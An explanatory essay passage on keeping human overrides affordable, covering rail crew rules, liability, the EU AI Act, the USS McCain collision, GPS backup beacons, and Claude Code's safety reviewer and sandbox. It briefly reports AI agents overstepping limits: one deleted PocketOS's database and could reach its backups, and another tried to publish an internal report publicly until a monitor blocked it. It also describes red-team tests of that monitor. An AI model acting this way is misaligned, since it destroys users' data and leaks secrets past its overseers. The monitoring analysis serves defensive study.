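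Branch noted that the FRA could not name any accident caused by having one crew member instead of two. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, also objects that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data show a need for a second person.

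The majority replied that major rail accidents are rare and that the FRA need not wait for enough of them to settle the question. Without the rule, according to METRO Magazine, railroads could have started using one-person crews without telling the FRA. The yearly reports should slowly provide the missing evidence, but only if the FRA approves some applications.

In 2019 the FRA had used the same lack of data to reach the opposite result. It withdrew its 2016 proposal because the data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and another court struck down that withdrawal in 2021. In 2024 the agency made the large railroads prove that one person is as safe. It had reinterpreted old research and pointed to newer trends, but it still had no figures comparing one-person and two-person crews, so the side that had to supply them would lose.

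The rule has survived a change of government. The Biden administration issued it, and the Trump administration defended it in court. The engineers' union BLET gave the Trump administration full credit for doing so. The rule applies equally to all the large railroads but not to the trucking companies that compete with them for freight. According to a study the railroads submitted, automation could give trucks an advantage in labour costs. If freight moved to the roads as a result, reduced safety there could offset some of the safety gained on the railways.

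### Liability, insurance and labour agreements

An override can also survive because removing it becomes expensive. At a failure rate of 0.01, the company worth $10 million that owns the $50 million plant gained $50,000 a year by removing its override, while everyone else lost $200,000. Suppose the law made the company insure the $40 million it could not pay. Without the override, expected claims would rise from $200,000 to $400,000 a year. An insurer that priced the risk correctly would raise the premium by $200,000, more than the company gained, so the company would keep the override. If the insurer charged every plant the same premium, the company would still remove the override.

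The railroad in the Lac-Mégantic disaster had C$25 million of liability insurance and went bankrupt. Victims and creditors received roughly C$450 million, most of it from other companies involved. A 2015 Canadian law requires railways to carry between C$25 million and C$1 billion of insurance, depending on the kind and amount of dangerous goods they move. The company that can prevent an accident therefore has to insure against more of its cost. It is hard to tell whether the law has protected any particular override, because Canada had already banned one-person crews on trains carrying dangerous goods within weeks of the accident.

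Liability has the same effect when a company can afford to pay. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had reached for a dropped phone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had done too little to keep drivers attentive and to restrict where they used the system. The jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver, but most of what Tesla was ordered to pay was punitive damages. Awards like this give companies a financial reason to build features that keep a driver ready to take over. But the split of blame suggests that a company may also keep a person at the controls partly so that someone else is responsible when things go wrong.

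A labour agreement can let the people who would be on board in an accident veto the removal of a control. In 2014 BNSF, one of the largest US railroads, and union negotiators agreed on a plan to run trains with one person on routes with Positive Train Control. Union members voted it down, and the conductors stayed. To win a later vote, BNSF would have had to offer better terms. But members were voting on their jobs as well as their safety, and an employer willing to pay enough could get them to agree even if keeping the control would be better for the public.

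### Formalities, old designs and jobs

A company can comply with a rule without making its override any more useful. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that human oversight is tricky and is not meant to deal with every risk. Article 14 of the Act calls for awareness of over-reliance, which a provider might try to satisfy with a paragraph in the manual. Article 14 does not itself require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. If deployers had to plant errors and report the results, a catch rate like the 13.6% in Anthropic's study would show that the check exists mainly on paper.

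A rule that requires a particular control can also keep it in place after something better is available. The 1948 weight rule for flight engineers outlasted most of the engineer's original duties. The machinery regulation mostly avoids this problem by stating what an emergency stop must achieve and leaving the mechanism to the manufacturer. The FRA's approval route can avoid the problem for train crews, but only if the agency will accept a different arrangement, such as a conductor who follows several trains by road.

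The railways also provide the best example of a rule that protected jobs. Firemen shovelled coal on steam locomotives. A 1937 agreement between railroads and unions kept them on many diesel locomotives, which burn no coal, and the unions defended them as lookouts and backups for the engineer. In 1963, arbitrators appointed under a special act of Congress found that about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels were unnecessary.

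The railroads make a similar argument about conductors today. More than 98.5% of about 13,500 public comments supported the FRA's rule, but people whose jobs are at stake are more likely to write, so the percentage doesn't measure safety. Their accounts of particular incidents are still evidence of what conductors do. A fair way to separate the two motives is to ask whether the job could be done as safely without the person, and the FRA applies that test to large railroads.

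### What the lasting rules share

Four of the requirements were still secure in late 2026: two pilots on European airliners, checks on US brokers' orders, manual shutdown of reactors, and emergency stops on EU machinery. The weight rule for flight engineers has gone, and the brake pedal standard is going.

All six rules bind every direct competitor, so equal treatment may be necessary, but it can't explain why only four lasted. Whether a rule requires a control or a result doesn't seem to matter either, since the lasting rules include both kinds. Who bears the burden of proof matches the outcomes better. In the four lasting cases, a company that wants to do without the safeguard has to justify doing so. By contrast, in 1981 the unions in practice had to show that a third crew member helped, and NHTSA's proposals would let carmakers drop the pedal before any federal test of how well the software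 drives.

Six cases are too few to establish this. If a feature were assigned to four of the six at random, it would have a one in 15 chance of matching the four that lasted. With four such features, the chance of at least one perfect match is roughly one in four. The cause could also run the other way, because a regulator that already wants to keep a control is likely to put the burden on those who want to remove it. Low cost is another possible explanation, at least for emergency stops and shutdown switches, which many companies might keep anyway.

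The FRA's reversal is better evidence, because the agency, the control and most of the research were the same in 2019 and 2024, although the government had changed. The rule is also only two years old, and the FRA has not yet had to apply it to a large railroad's one-person operation.

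## Which designs make an override cheap enough to keep?

Many companies would keep an emergency stop even without a rule, because a button costs little. Other overrides cost more, but designers can often lower that cost or get more protection for the same money. Either change lowers the failure rate at which the override breaks even, so it stays worth keeping as the automation improves. Plants do this by requiring two of three sensors to agree before a shutdown, which prevents most false trips.

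### Keeping checks out of the way

A check is most burdensome when work has to wait for it. Claude Code's two-stage reviewer shortens the wait by running its slow check only on actions that the quick one flags. In Anthropic's March test, the quick check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. If the quick check took 0.3 seconds and the slow one took five (both figures are invented), the average harmless action would wait 0.3 + 0.085 × 5 seconds, or about 0.7 seconds, instead of five. Anthropic also gives both stages the same text apart from the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first one's processing.

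The weakness is that the slow check never examines a dangerous action that the quick one lets through.

Other checks can wait until after the agent acts. Claude Code lets the agent edit most project files without a review partly because the user can inspect the edits later in version control, which records each saved version of the code. A later check doesn't delay the agent's work, but it helps only if the damage can still be repaired, and it would have come too late to save PocketOS's database.

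### Fewer and weightier decisions

Suppose a coding agent asks for approval before every command, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and each prompt takes ten seconds to answer. These numbers are illustrative, but in Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a person would answer about 7,350 prompts (1,000 / 0.136) for each dangerous command caught, which would take about 20 hours.

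Now suppose the program shows the user only the 20 actions in every 1,000 that are irreversible. The user spends a minute on each and catches half of the dangerous ones. Reviewing every 1,000 actions then takes 20 minutes and yields half a catch on average, so one catch takes 40 minutes, about a thirtieth of the time it took before. The table shows how this result changes under different assumptions.

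| Actions shown per 1,000 | Time on each | Share of dangerous commands caught | Time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 13.6% | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 minute | 50% | 33 hours |
| 200 | 1 minute | 50% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 20 | 1 minute | 17% | 2 hours |
| 20 | 1 minute | 50% | 40 minutes |

Most of the time saved comes from showing the user fewer actions. If the user still saw all 1,000 and spent a minute on each, each catch would take more time than it did at the start, even with the higher catch rate. The 50% catch rate is optimistic, since the testers caught only about 17% even early in a session, though the 39% rejection rate for whole plans suggests that people look harder at bigger decisions. But even at 17%, each catch would take only a tenth as much time as it did with every action shown.

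The most important assumption here is that the program picks the right 20 actions. If only half of the dangerous commands were among them, each catch would take 80 minutes and the other half would run without a human check. If fewer than about 27% were among them, the user would catch fewer dangerous commands than by clicking through all 1,000 prompts. The time per catch would still look good, so a company that tracked only that figure would not notice.

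Sorting actions is difficult because the same command can be harmless or irreversible depending on the circumstances. A command that resets a project to its last saved version is harmless if the programmer has saved everything, but otherwise destroys unsaved work. Anthropic's reviewer now receives the project's current status before it evaluates such a command. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private destination.

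This kind of context seems to help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks, but the reviewer also caught about half of its earlier misses in a set Apollo had kept secret.

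Designers can also make the few remaining decisions easier to make well. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting software verify whatever needs no judgement, and offering the person several options at an important step instead of a single recommendation, which they could approve without reading. Choosing between options at least requires comparing them. They also suggest asking the reviewer which assumption the approval rests on. These proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, and their effect on agents still needs testing.

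### Making actions reversible

If a mistake is easy to reverse, nobody has to approve the action beforehand. Developers of AI agents mainly use sandboxes, snapshots and staged release to limit or reverse the damage a mistake can do.

A sandbox keeps most mistakes in a space the user can repair or discard. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code and reported that it had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Codex's sandbox also lets most actions run without approval.

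Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer, such as updating a live website, breaks the isolation. Each exception to the isolation saves an interruption but weakens the protection, and a user who gets tired of configuring exceptions may turn the sandbox off.

A snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state, can take up little space because the storage software only has to keep the old version of whatever changes afterwards. If an agent alters one gigabyte of a 500-gigabyte database, the snapshot takes up roughly one gigabyte. Claude Code's checkpoints work similarly for the files the agent edits. Replit's rollback function recovered Jason Lemkin's database in 2025.

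Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. If a shop takes 40 orders after the agent makes a mistake but before anyone notices, restoring the earlier snapshot erases those orders unless someone has another record of them. The agent must be unable to delete the snapshots. PocketOS had backups, but the agent could reach them with the same access that let it delete the database.

In a staged release, a change reaches a few people first and the rest only if nothing goes wrong. For a coding agent, the first stage is usually a pull request. When GitHub introduced its Copilot coding agent in 2025, a person had to approve a project's automated workflows before they ran on the agent's code, and the developer who assigned the task could not give the final approval. According to Anthropic, a team at Adobe was using agents in 2026 to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90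 countries. Engineers there receive finished pull requests to review before the work reaches customers.

After the review, a company can release the change gradually. If a website has a million users and 1% of them get the new version first, a glaring fault reaches 10,000 people instead of a million. Rare faults can still get through. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000. Gradual release also delays urgent changes, such as a fix for a security flaw that attackers are already using.

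None of these methods can undo a leak. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, someone could have deleted the page but not any copies other people had made. A system therefore has to prevent leaks, either by checking outgoing data or by keeping secrets where the agent cannot read them.

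### A control people use every day

A control that people need for their ordinary work takes little extra money or effort to keep as an override, and they practise using it without special drills. Claude Code users, for instance, interrupt the agent the same way whether it is about to delete something or has only misunderstood a request. The control still has to be easy to use under pressure, and the ordinary controls on some US Navy destroyers were not.

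On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, and ten sailors died. On older destroyers, sailors set the speed with physical levers. The *McCain*'s newer bridge system replaced the levers with touchscreens and let the crew transfer control of the steering and the engines between several stations.

Minutes before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and manage the speed at the same time. He ordered a sailor at the neighbouring station to take over the engines. During the transfer, the crew accidentally moved the steering to that station too. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, and nobody realised that steering control was now at the station beside him.

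The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The touchscreen showed separate throttles for the two propeller shafts, and the crew had not linked them, so the sailor slowed only the left one. According to the Navy's 2017 report, the right shaft stayed at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds. The uneven thrust helped turn the ship left into the tanker's path. The two ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

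In its 2019 findings, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made a mistake more likely. The crew had been steering in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other's agreement. The NTSB noted that operators generally prefer mechanical throttles because they can immediately feel what they have done. Two levers side by side also make it obvious when one is set lower than the other.

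When the Navy surveyed its crews after the accident, they overwhelmingly wanted physical throttles back. In August 2019, the Navy announced it would return them to destroyers with the touchscreen system. It first had to develop and test new hardware and software, and it planned the first installation for summer 2020. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's ship programmes, expected the throttles to come as a kit that was fairly easy to install, but the Navy still had to pay to change the controls a second time.

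Levers address the mismatched engines but not the accidental transfer of steering. To prevent that, the system could require confirmation at both stations before a transfer, as its normal mode did. But a failed station may be unable to confirm, so the crew would still need a way to take control from it, and a sailor could use that by mistake too. Everyday use also gives sailors practice only in routine tasks. A sailor who moves a throttle every hour will know how it feels but may never have practised what to do when the steering seems to fail.

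### A smaller fallback instead of none

Keeping only part of a fallback is sometimes the best way to afford it. Before satellite navigation, most US pilots found their way with ground radio beacons called VORs, which show an aircraft's direction from the station. The FAA counted 967 of them in a 2011 proposal. More than 80% were past their economic service life, running the network cost over $110 million a year, and replacing all of it would have cost more than $1 billion. By then, most instrument flights could use GPS, but jamming or a fault could interrupt it over a wide area.

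The FAA decided to keep enough beacons for pilots to fly through a GPS outage or land safely. According to Lynch's *FAA Releases VOR Decommissioning Policy*, it originally planned to shut down more than 500, but pilots' groups and others in the industry argued for a larger network. The final policy in 2016 listed 308 for removal. By July 2025, the FAA had shut down 200 beacons in the contiguous United States and planned to shut down 102 more and keep 594, according to its *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025).

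The smaller network is meant to provide nearly continuous coverage from 5,000 feet above the ground, so that pilots can fly from beacon to beacon through a GPS outage. It is also meant to keep them within 100 nautical miles of an airport where they can land on instruments without GPS, and the FAA designated 194 airports for this purpose. It also kept most of the beacons in the western mountains, where pilots need them to follow safe routes over high ground.

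Fewer beacons can cover the country because the FAA tested their signals and approved many for use at longer range. At 5,000 feet, the standard range rose from 40 to 70 nautical miles. In theory, each beacon then covers about three times the area, and aircraft need no new equipment. With fewer beacons, though, coverage is patchier at lower altitudes.

The FAA's briefings do not give the actual savings, but its 2011 figures allow a rough estimate. Each beacon cost about $114,000 a year to run and would have cost about $1 million to replace. If costs fell in proportion to the number of beacons, closing 215 of them saved about $24 million a year and avoided about $220 million in replacement costs. This estimate leaves out the cost of the closures themselves, which required the FAA to study each beacon, ask for public comments and redraw the routes that depended on it.

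By 2026 the argument for a fallback had become stronger. Cases of aircraft losing GPS rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, according to an official of the airline association IATA quoted in Airport Industry-News' *EASA publishes plan to mitigate risks posed by GNSS interference*. The European plan described in the article calls for a minimum network of traditional navigation aids. In the United States, a medical plane crashed into New Mexico's Capitan Mountains at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026). A beacon might not have helped, because the beacon network is not guaranteed to provide continuous coverage close to the ground.

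Meanwhile, the programme that was reshaping the network ran short of money. Lawrence (2026), in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, announced that the programme would close in July 2026, after shutting down 215 beacons out of a revised total of 219. That would leave about 681, more than planned, although the FAA may still retire others. Running the 681 would cost about $77 million a year at the 2011 rate. If preventing deaths were their only benefit, valued at about $13 million per life, they would have to save about six lives a year to justify that cost. They also prevent delays and diversions, so the number needed is lower.

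The FAA has more beacons than planned, but coverage still has gaps. Its *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026) attributes these to weak spots found in test flights, the programme's early end and the many beacons that are out of service. Pilots cannot reasonably work out where the gaps are, so the document proposes shading them on charts. Most of the equipment is more than 30 years old, and Lawrence reports that the FAA has no contract to buy replacements. The agency is considering stripping some units for parts. Shrinking the fallback network cut its running costs, but the FAA still needs a budget to keep the remaining beacons working.

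Aircraft also need the equipment to navigate without GPS, and pilots need the practice. Airliners must carry a navigation system that works without GPS, and many can use a separate network of distance-measuring beacons, which the FAA is expanding. But private aircraft with an enhanced form of GPS need no alternative, so some may have no receiver for the beacons. The FAA's *Proposed Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation* (2012) promised that pilot training would continue to include some beacon navigation. Initial training is probably not enough, judging by how badly the airline pilots in Casner's experiment did with older radio navigation. The FAA now advises pilots to practise landing approaches with the beacons, without loading the approach into their GPS.
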